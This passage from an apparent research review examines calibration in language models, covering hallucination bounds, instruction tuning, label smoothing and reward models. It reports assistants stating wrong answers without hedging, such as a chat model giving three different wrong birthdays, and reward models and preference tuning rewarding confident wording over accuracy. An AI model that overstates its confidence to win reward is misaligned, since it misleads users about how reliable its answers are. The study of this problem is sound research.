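For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose that 20% of 100 million training examples give a birthday that appears only once. The more specific bound for arbitrary facts then implies that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least

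0.2 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 10⁸)/10⁴ = 0.18.

A model may also make errors because it can't represent a pattern. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't use "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". If the two sentences are equally common, its error rate on them is at least one half.

### Errors without overconfidence

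None of these results implies that a base model is overconfident. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a model can give each of the 365 dates the same probability, about 0.3%. It will be right about 0.3% of the time, so its ECE on such questions is zero, although nearly all its answers are wrong. Likewise, the trigram model can give "her mind" and "his mind" 50% each and be right half the time.

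The bounds show that matching real text produces errors, but they don't predict overconfidence, such as giving one of those dates a probability of 90%. A model can match real text without favouring any one unknown date.

Users can easily confuse the two problems because a wrong date looks the same in both cases. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, was asked three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. It stated each one without hedging, but the disagreement between them indicates low sampled confidence. The paper argues that such guessing persists because of later training and benchmarks that reward it.

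### Repetition, rare facts and other features of the data

Several features of a corpus could affect calibration, including how often it repeats text, how many of its facts are rare, how much of it is synthetic and how rarely its writers express doubt. Researchers have tested repetition and rarity in controlled experiments, but not while pretraining a large model. The effects of synthetic text late in pretraining and of how rarely writers express doubt are still conjecture.

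Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied both repetition and rarity. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%, and miscalibration, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, also rose. A larger share of rare facts therefore caused more errors and worsened calibration, at least in these very simple models.

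Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on 10,000 synthetic biographies. In one run with the smallest T5 model, about 28% of the facts appeared only once. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. The model generated the repeated facts too often, but those facts were true, which is the trade-off that the bound allows.

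Miao and Kearns measured how often a model generates a fact, not whether its confidence in an answer matches its accuracy, so their results don't show that duplicated web text makes models overconfident in their answers. The benefit of repetition also depended on the model. In GPT-2, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but late repetition increased it. The GPT-2 result is probably the more relevant one, because GPT-2 has the same decoder-only design as most current language models.

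*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) measured ECE during pretraining itself, in a controlled experiment on text generated from artificial grammars. It compared models trained with and without metadata, which is extra information about a document placed before its text. ECE fell during training in both cases, with no significant difference between them. The comparison is clean because the grammars are known exactly, but it is weak evidence about web text.

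Most of the available evidence on late pretraining concerns capability. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that introducing a specialised mix of data near the end of pretraining improved the OLMo 2 models on many benchmarks. These gains don't show whether the mix helped calibration. A proper test would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with synthetic text and one without, and compare their calibration on questions where their accuracy is equal.

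Web text plausibly teaches models to sound certain, but this affects their wording more than their probabilities. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence to admit that it has no idea, because its training text doesn't contain such retractions. They don't count how often writers express doubt. Even if doubt is rare in web text, a model could spread its probability over many answers and state each one without hedging. Its sampled confidence would then be calibrated, even though its wording expressed no doubt.

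Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, come closest to testing where stated confidence comes from. For each answer, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the confidence request and the number the model gave. They estimated which documents had more influence on that number by checking whether training on a document would shift the model's input embeddings in a similar direction to training on the model's own response.

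The pretraining documents about the question had more influence in about 43% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model, and in about 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model may therefore rely more on generic language about confidence, but Xia and colleagues caution that individual influence estimates are noisy. Both models had also been post-trained, and the experiment didn't test whether changing the pretraining text changes stated confidence.

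## Instruction tuning: LLaMA fine-tuned on Alpaca and OpenAssistant

Instruction tuning keeps the loss of pretraining, but the model now trains on far less text and often goes through it several times. Zhu and colleagues ran an early controlled experiment on what this does to calibration. They started with LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and tuned copies of it on two datasets:

- Alpaca has 52,000 instructions with responses. An OpenAI GPT model generated them from 175 human-written tasks.
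- OpenAssistant has conversations written by volunteers. The researchers took about 11,000 single-turn exchanges in English.

The researchers sampled Alpaca and OpenAssistant to the same size for the comparison. On each dataset, they fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA by updating every weight and another with a LoRA adapter. Every run lasted three epochs (passes through the data), and after each epoch they measured ECE on the tasks they had used for Pythia: ordinary text, facts and MMLU.

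Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca worsened it most, full fine-tuning on OpenAssistant worsened it less, and in almost every run ECE rose with more epochs. With LoRA, the changes between epochs were small, often about 0.001. Accuracy stayed broadly stable, so most of the change in calibration must come from confidence. The paper reports ECE only in a bar chart, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

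MMLU was a partial exception. After one epoch, both the model fully tuned on OpenAssistant and the one tuned on Alpaca with LoRA were better calibrated than LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the first epoch made the model better at following instructions. Two more epochs of full tuning on OpenAssistant quickly raised ECE.

### Does machine-written data do more harm?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. When they converted the responses into vectors that represent meaning and plotted them, OpenAssistant's were spread fairly evenly, while Alpaca's formed dense clusters, probably because the GPT model had expanded each seed task into many similar ones. If so, one epoch of Alpaca may work a little like several epochs of a smaller dataset.

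They call this a presumption and didn't test it. The two datasets also differ in author, tone and subject, any of which could matter. Removing near-duplicates from Alpaca and comparing the result with a random sample of Alpaca of the same size could help separate these explanations.

Later results suggest that machine authorship alone isn't the cause. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned newer base models on Alpaca, Tulu 3 and OpenHermes. For Mistral-7B, ECE on MMLU was 0.134 after Alpaca, 0.096 after Tulu 3 and 0.071 after OpenHermes. The order was the same for LLaMA3-8B. OpenHermes harmed calibration least in both models, though it too is mostly machine-written. For Gemma2-2B, ECE was between 0.34 and 0.35 with all three datasets.

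Human-written data can also badly harm calibration. Databricks, a software company, made the Dolly models by tuning Pythia on about 15,000 instructions and responses written by its employees. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared Dolly and Pythia models on sentences from medical abstracts. The models had to classify each sentence as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

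| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 0.131 | 1.32 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.363 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 0.149 | 1.32 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.564 | 0.53 |

Chance accuracy is 25%, and the entropy of an even guess among four options is 1.39, so all four models were guessing. The Pythia models spread their probability almost evenly, as they should when guessing, while the Dolly models concentrated it on one option. Accuracy fell by only one or two points, so nearly all the added error comes from higher confidence. The comparison is unusually clear because each Dolly model was fine-tuned directly from a Pythia model, but it covers only one task, which none of the models could do.

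### Repeated fitting

The effect of extra epochs has a simple explanation in the loss. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

Suppose the model already gives the right answer to a training example with a gap of 2. Its confidence is 88% and its loss is 0.127. Widening the gap to 4 raises confidence to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.018. Training to reduce the loss therefore still pushes the model toward higher confidence, even though its answer stays the same.

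On new questions the same change can be harmful. If the model is right on 80% of them, its average loss at a gap of 2 is

0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.527,

and at a gap of 4 it is

0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 4.018 = 0.818.

So the loss on the training examples falls while the loss on new questions rises. The loss on new questions is lowest at a logit gap of only 1.39, which gives 80% confidence. Guo and colleagues described the same overfitting in image classifiers. Pretraining is less prone to it because the model trains on far more text and sees much less of it more than once.

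More data doesn't necessarily make a fine-tuned model less confident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama3-8B on two versions of Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. With 580 training examples, the model had an ECE of 0.205 and an accuracy of 78.0% on the test questions. With 2,258 examples, ECE was 0.148 and accuracy was 84.5%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 98.5% with the smaller dataset and 99.3% with the larger. The larger dataset would then have lowered ECE only by raising accuracy.

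Those runs used LoRA, so LoRA doesn't guarantee good calibration. Zhu and colleagues think it helped LLaMA by reducing catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Another possibility is that LoRA fitted the data more slowly. They compared LoRA with full tuning after equal numbers of epochs, and comparing them at equal training loss would help separate the two explanations.

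### Training on what the model already knows

A model should overfit fastest on examples it can already answer, since it has little left to learn from them. Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting questions into "known" and "unknown", according to whether the model could already answer them correctly. They then built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The sets ranged from entirely unknown to entirely known.

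ECE rose with the share of known questions in the training set, on OpenBookQA and on two other test sets. Even a training set with one known question in five gave worse calibration than one with none. When the model trained on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising, whereas the two rose together when it trained on unknown questions.

Fine-tuning on known questions also made confidence less informative about whether an answer was right. Average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers, and the AUROC after 600 steps was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model tuned on unknown questions. The pattern in ECE also appeared in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and in Llama3-8B when the researchers updated all its weights instead of using LoRA.

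The selection of questions may explain part of this. If a training set contains only questions that the model already gets right, the calibrated confidence for that set is 100%. The model can then lower its cross-entropy loss simply by raising the probability of whichever answer it already ranks first. If the model gets a fifth of the questions wrong, the best confidence in its original answers is about 80%.

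This can't be the full explanation. It predicts the lowest ECE when the share of known questions matches the model's test accuracy, but Wang and colleagues found the lowest ECE with no known questions. Repeated fitting could account for the difference, since it raises confidence whatever the mix of known and unknown questions.

Deleting known questions does not reliably improve calibration. Removing 25% of them improved it on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues had more success with CogCalib, which keeps the known questions, identifies them during training by their low loss, and penalizes high confidence on them. One version cut ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.112 to 0.025, while accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied the penalty to every question or to a random set as large as the known one, so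 the penalty seems best limited to known questions.

All these models were already instruction-tuned, and the new training used narrow sets of questions. The results are therefore direct evidence about adapting an assistant to a task, but weaker evidence about using a broad mixture of data to turn a base model into an assistant.

### Facts the model doesn't know

A second line of research seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that unknown examples are the harmful ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed the sorting method that Wang and colleagues later used. Gekhman's team prompted a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, with each question many times, using different worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown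 facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after five to ten epochs, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 epochs it had learned all of them, and it made more errors on other questions. A linear equation fitted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

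accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has fitted. If half the set is known, accuracy is 40.6% when the model has fitted only that half and 36.4% when it has fitted the unknown half as well.

Accuracy fell most when all the training facts were unknown to the model. On test questions that the original model had answered reliably, accuracy was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs. If confidence had stayed at 95%, this fall would have produced about 40 points of overconfidence. But Gekhman and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the true effect on calibration could be smaller.

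Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it knew before fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall like this when they left out the unknown facts.

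The researchers compared three possible causes:

- Imitation: the model learns to give an answer whether or not it knows one.
- Limited capacity: new facts take up space that old facts need.
- Interference: new facts disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

To separate the three explanations, they taught the model facts about invented entities, giving some realistic names and others random identifiers. Facts about entities with realistic names caused forgetting, which increased sharply as the model learned more of them. For example, learning that a fictional city called Bergadena was in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. This favours interference, since under the other two explanations both kinds of name should cause forgetting.

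LoRA did little to preserve the model's knowledge of old facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried several methods that restrict changes to the weights, including LoRA, and accuracy on those facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for ordinary tuning. Penalizing departures from an earlier copy's output probabilities worked much better, limiting the drop in accuracy to about two points. These results make it less likely that LoRA preserved LLaMA's calibration by protecting its factual knowledge.

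Forgetting was smaller on real instruction data. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned the same Qwen2.5 model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest value in any run. Early training had raised accuracy, however, so the final value was only 2.6 points below the base model's. Forgetting on this scale could add a few points of overconfidence to a tuned model, but it could not produce a gap as large as Dolly's.

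Other work gives more direct reasons to expect misplaced confidence. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews work by Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that a tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those responses were specific and unhedged, its guesses will be too. The paper also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that newly learned answers become much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A wrong answer can therefore gain probability without evidence for it.

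The findings on known and unknown data are compatible. Wang and colleagues measured ECE over a few hundred steps, mostly on questions where practice improves general performance, while Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy over as many as 50 epochs, on isolated facts that teach the model little about one another. Unknown examples may therefore help calibration early in training by keeping confidence down, then harm it once the model has memorized them. Measuring ECE at every epoch in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment would test this.

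### One-hot targets and label smoothing

In ordinary instruction tuning, the target at each step is one-hot: it gives 100% to the next token of the example response and nothing to any other token. Label smoothing softens the target. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, the right token gets

1 − β + β/K,

and every other token gets β/K. With two options and β = 0.1, the targets are 95% and 5%. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.94 between the logits. It is 0.227 at a gap of 2, 0.199 at 2.94 and 0.218 at 4, so the model no longer gains by becoming ever more confident.

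Huang and colleagues tested this by tuning each model without smoothing (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.1). The table shows each model's ECE on MMLU in that order.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

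ECE fell in all nine cases. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most, so it can't explain the improvement.

This is good evidence that smoothing works, but it doesn't show that one-hot targets are the original cause of the miscalibration. Pretraining uses one-hot targets too, and base models are often well calibrated. Across many similar contexts, different tokens come next, so the targets average out to the true probabilities. One-hot targets become a problem mainly when the model can memorize which token follows in each example.

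Smoothing also isn't a proper loss, because the true probabilities don't minimize it. If an answer is right 60% of the time and the vocabulary is large, a confidence of about 54% minimizes the smoothed loss. Given unlimited data, smoothing would make a model underconfident. It helps here because it counteracts overconfidence from other sources, and the best β depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise be.

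Among three LLaMA3 models tuned on the same data, smoothing clearly helped the one with 8 billion parameters but helped the 3-billion and 1-billion models much less. Huang and colleagues explain this with a limit on how confident a model can be. Each logit is the dot product of the model's final internal vector and a vector for the token. If the individual entries are bounded, the largest possible logits grow with the square root of the hidden size, which is the number of entries in each vector. A small hidden size therefore limits how far one token's logit can rise above the others, and a large vocabulary leaves more competing tokens to share the remaining probability. A small model with a large vocabulary might be unable to become very overconfident, so smoothing would have little to correct.

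Gemma2-2B is a problem for this explanation. It has a hidden size of only 2,304 and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, but it had the highest ECE in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues think its soft cap on logits lets small models become overconfident. But a cap makes large logits smaller, which by their own theorem should make extreme confidence harder to reach. Size may affect how much smoothing helps, but the cause remains unclear.

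### Ranking answers and judging code

The results so far mostly concern the level of confidence. The evidence is much more mixed on whether tuning also affects how well confidence ranks a model's answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models, before and after fine-tuning for translation, question answering or mathematics, for a total of 216 combinations. It measured this ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the least confident outputs first removes the worst ones first, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random.

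The ratio got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, with 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements statistically significant. Neither direction was the general tendency, but individual changes could be large, and the ratio fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. The scores also became less useful for identifying correct answers in 35 of 72 cases.

These results don't contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, because the prediction-rejection ratio, like AUROC, depends only on the ranking of outputs by confidence, not on the level of confidence. The same work found that after tuning, scores based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, while scores based on agreement between several outputs tended towards underconfidence. The effect of tuning therefore depends partly on how the researcher measures confidence.

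Code generation shows why higher token probabilities can be misleading. A program is right if it passes its tests, but the model assigns probabilities to tokens as it writes them. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives an example of two programs for the same task, one that compares every pair of elements in a list and one that compares only neighbouring elements. The second program fails, but the model was about equally confident in both. Each line of the second program is ordinary code, and its mistake is leaving out the comparisons between elements that aren't neighbours.

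Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two code models, OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. They found that tuning can make a model more certain about failing programs without consistently improving how well its uncertainty separates them from passing ones. A model may learn what good code looks like from instruction data more readily than it learns to tell whether a particular program works. Separation was weak across four tuned models and two benchmarks, where even the best of 17 uncertainty scores had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70.

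### Which distribution does the loss calibrate to?

Instruction tuning uses a proper loss, which should produce calibrated models under the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues. However, the theory applies only when the test questions come from the training distribution and the model has a low loss on new examples.

Overfitting breaks the second condition even when the first holds. When Wang and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA and tested it on held-out OpenBookQA questions, ECE was still 0.112. A change of subject then made matters worse:

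| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 0.112 | 96.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 0.135 | 97.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 0.180 | 97.1% |
| MMLU psychology | 73.5% | 0.234 | 96.9% |

If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the last column is its average confidence. The values in that column hardly change between rows, while accuracy falls by 11 points. The model seems to have learned a level of confidence from OpenBookQA and kept it on harder questions.

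A single correction doesn't fix this miscalibration. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often doesn't suit another. Wang and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B on HotpotQA, which has open-ended questions, and chose a temperature on the same dataset. That temperature cut ECE from 0.288 to 0.214 on law questions from MMLU, but raised it from 0.127 to 0.407 on OpenBookQA. Part of the failure may come from the switch from written answers to multiple choice, since token-probability confidence is computed differently for the two.

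Overconfidence can also spread beyond the content of the tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on a multilingual version of MMLU. Calibration was worse after tuning in every language tested, including languages that the tuning data probably didn't contain. This suggests that the models learned something more general than confidence in particular answers.

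Huang and colleagues offer a formal reason for such failures. They cite an upper bound on calibration error outside the training distribution. This bound rises as a model's features become more redundant. Earlier work found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, so fine-tuning loosens the bound. A looser bound allows a larger error but doesn't show that the error grows.

The proper loss is most likely to help calibration when the tuning data resemble the test data in subject, difficulty and format, and when training stops before held-out loss rises. The data also need to include questions the model gets wrong, in roughly the proportion it will meet later. Models can be well calibrated after instruction tuning. The version of Zephyr with only supervised tuning stayed calibrated, and in one Qwen3-4B experiment supervised tuning lowered ECE.

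It isn't clear how much of LLaMA's increase in calibration error came from overfitting and how much from the change of distribution. None of Zhu and colleagues' three tasks used held-out responses from Alpaca or OpenAssistant. If ECE had also risen on those responses, overfitting would be the more likely cause, but if it had stayed low, the model would have been calibrated to its instruction data and miscalibrated only on other data.

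## Reward models that favour confident answers

The judgements used in preference tuning can depend on how an answer sounds as well as whether it is right. If judges prefer confident wording, the assistant may learn to sound confident even on questions it gets wrong.

### From the judge to the assistant

The preference passes through two rounds of training. Developers first train a reward model R on pairs of responses by minimizing

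−ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ converts a difference in scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first response. Suppose two responses give the same answer, but one opens with "I'm not sure". If judges choose the response without that opening 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when that response scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher. The reward model then correctly predicts how often judges choose each response.

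In the second round, the assistant writes responses and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If judges prefer confident answers 60:40, an assistant that never hedges gets the highest average reward, so training can remove nearly all hedging. Developers usually penalize large departures from the starting model, which limits the change. DPO uses the same kind of pairs, so a model trained with it can learn the same preference.

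### Annotators and hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted weakeners (such as "I'm not sure, maybe") and strengtheners (such as "I'm 100% certain") in four preference datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The judges therefore tended to reject expressions of doubt, but they did not favour emphatic certainty.

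An assistant can sound certain just by leaving out hedges. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw the opening of an AI agent's answer to a hard question about a capital city and chose whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with strengtheners, which are words that express certainty.

The reward model's preference was much stronger than the judges'. On short responses about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for those with strengtheners and −1.86 for those with weakeners. Under the loss above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements corresponds to judges choosing the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the actual pairs, they chose plain texts only about 9% more often. The comparison is rough because the test responses were short templates unlike most of the training texts. But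 *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models also magnify other small biases in their training data, and that their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

The counts don't prove that hedging caused the rejections. People hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. A better test would be to show annotators the same answer with and without the hedge.

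Zhou and colleagues also compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The base and instruction-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. The change in wording therefore appeared at preference tuning, at least in these older models.

### The same answer with a different number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on identical answers with different confidence ratings. They used RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of responses, one known to be better than the other. They added a line to each response stating its confidence as a random whole number, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The prompt included an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10.

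The table gives the results for two reward models and for Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model that can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a score for each response.

| Share of pairs in which the model | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| chose the better response, without ratings | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| chose the high rating on a good response | 97% | 97% | 60% |
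| chose the high rating on a bad response | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| chose the better response when it had the low rating and the worse one had the high rating | 41% | 48% | 64% |

These models rewarded a high confidence rating on both good and bad responses, whereas a useful reward model would penalise it on bad ones. The rating often led ArmoRM to reverse a choice it otherwise made correctly.

All 15 reward models that Leng and colleagues tested usually chose the high confidence rating on bad responses. Part of this effect came from the instruction in the prompt. Without it, ArmoRM chose the high rating on 53% of bad responses, down from 87%, and two models chose the low rating more often. The test is also somewhat artificial. One of its responses explains how to detail a car and ends with a confidence of 2, which would look odd to most judges. Preference data rarely contain such ratings.

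*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is a newer replication that used ordinary hedges. It tested five reward models, including some near the top of current leaderboards, on four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

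Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's internal vectors that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but scored hedged answers higher on questions where they couldn't. The reward models therefore contained some information about their own errors, which the bias had hidden. The results show that the bias persists in newer reward models, but they don't show that assistants learn it from them, because Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected scores.

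### What happened when the reward changed

Leng and colleagues did train assistants. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and ran PPO on 20,480 prompts, in four ways:

- Plain PPO used the original reward model and never asked for a confidence rating.
- PPO with ratings used the same reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a rating.
- PPO-M used the same prompts as PPO with ratings, but with a corrected reward model. The researchers had fine-tuned it to score high ratings above low ones on chosen responses, and low ratings above high ones on rejected responses.
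- PPO-C also asked for ratings, but removed them before the original reward model scored the response. A formula then adjusted the score.

The formula for PPO-C is

reward = r + w(r − r̄)(s − 0.5), with w = 2.

Here r is the score without the rating, r̄ is a running average of these scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose r̄ is 1. For a response that scores 3, a rating of 10 raises the reward to 5 and a rating of 0 lowers it to 1. For a response that scores −1, a rating of 10 lowers the reward to −3 and a rating of 0 raises it to 1.

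Fine-tuning for PPO-M changed the Llama reward model as intended. The model chose the high rating on 38% of bad responses, down from 94%, while its accuracy on pairs without ratings hardly changed.

The researchers tested the assistants on six datasets: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, a set of professional questions from MMLU, Object Counting from BIG-bench, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and SciQ (school science). The assistants answered either directly or after written reasoning, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. With two models and two styles, this makes 24 combinations. Their simple averages are:

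| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 56.7% | 0.378 | 94.5% | 0.56 |
| Plain PPO | 59.4% | 0.362 | 95.6% | 0.56 |
| PPO with ratings | 59.2% | 0.388 | 98.0% | 0.53 |
| PPO-M | 59.9% | 0.307 | 90.7% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 59.7% | 0.298 | 89.5% | 0.56 |

The sum of accuracy and ECE is again the average confidence if the model is overconfident at every level, and an upper limit otherwise.

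The most direct comparison is between PPO with ratings and PPO-M, because only the reward model differs. ECE was lower with the corrected reward model in all 24 combinations, by an average of 0.081, and accuracy was almost the same. For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA directly, ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.121. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias can cause stated overconfidence. But the average ECE was still 0.307 after the correction, so most of the overconfidence remained.

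Even the fall of 0.081 probably overstates the effect of the bias, because PPO-M removes the bonus for high ratings but also rewards the assistant for low ratings on poor responses. A neutral reward would ignore the rating, as PPO-C does when w approaches zero. For Llama3-8B answering directly, average ECE over the six datasets was 0.426 for the instruction-tuned starting model and 0.459 after PPO with ratings. With PPO-C it was 0.410 at w = 0.5, 0.370 at w = 1 and 0.334 at w = 2. A nearly neutral reward therefore left calibration close to where it began, and the larger improvements came from rewarding low ratings on poor responses.

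The corrections were also fragile. When Leng and colleagues combined PPO-M with PPO-C, the same average ECE was 0.436, worse than with either method alone. They suggest that the corrected reward model, which they had fine-tuned only on responses with ratings, gave unreliable scores once PPO-C removed the ratings. In another variant, they fine-tuned the reward model on both the ordinary preference loss and the corrective one, and ECE was 0.453, almost as high as with the biased reward.

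The corrections also did not make the assistants' ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.56 after instruction tuning and 0.56 after either correction. On TruthfulQA, the model favoured a rating of 10 after plain PPO and 9 after PPO-M. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore seems to come from lower ratings overall.

This is partly because the PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the best rating is 10 for any response that the assistant expects to score above average and 0 for any other. A reward based on the Brier score would instead make 6 the best rating for an answer that is right 60% of the time. Both methods also depend on which responses judges prefer rather than which are correct.

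### Changing the preference pairs

Leng and colleagues ran a similar test on models already tuned with DPO. They continued training on new preference pairs, either in the ordinary way or with extra terms that favoured high ratings on chosen responses and low ratings on rejected ones. These are the average ECEs over the six datasets and both answer styles:

| Model | Original DPO | More ordinary DPO | DPO with rating terms |
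|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.362 | 0.283 | 0.224 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.423 | 0.418 | 0.293 |

More than half of Mistral's improvement came from the additional training alone, while nearly all of Llama's came from the rating terms. The Llama result is therefore clearer evidence that the content of the preferences matters.

*LoVeC* (2025) supports this conclusion with preference pairs built to reward calibrated confidence in long answers. Before this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was severely overconfident. Supervised tuning did not fix the problem, but DPO on the pairs largely did. Preference tuning can therefore make a model's stated confidence either too high or better calibrated, depending on the pairs.

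### Confidence was already high

The evidence that ordinary preference tuning makes models overstate their confidence is weaker than the tests on reward models suggest. Leng and colleagues compared released Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B models before and after preference tuning. On CommonsenseQA, the instruction-tuned models used a wider range of confidence ratings, while the preference-tuned models gave mostly high ones. But in their own training runs, models trained with plain PPO had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than models with instruction tuning alone in 13 of the 24 combinations, although they say in their summary that PPO made calibration worse.

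A rise in accuracy accounts for much of this difference. When Llama3-8B reasoned before answering GSM8K questions, plain PPO raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and cut ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. Accuracy plus ECE rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, so stated confidence probably rose slightly even as calibration improved.

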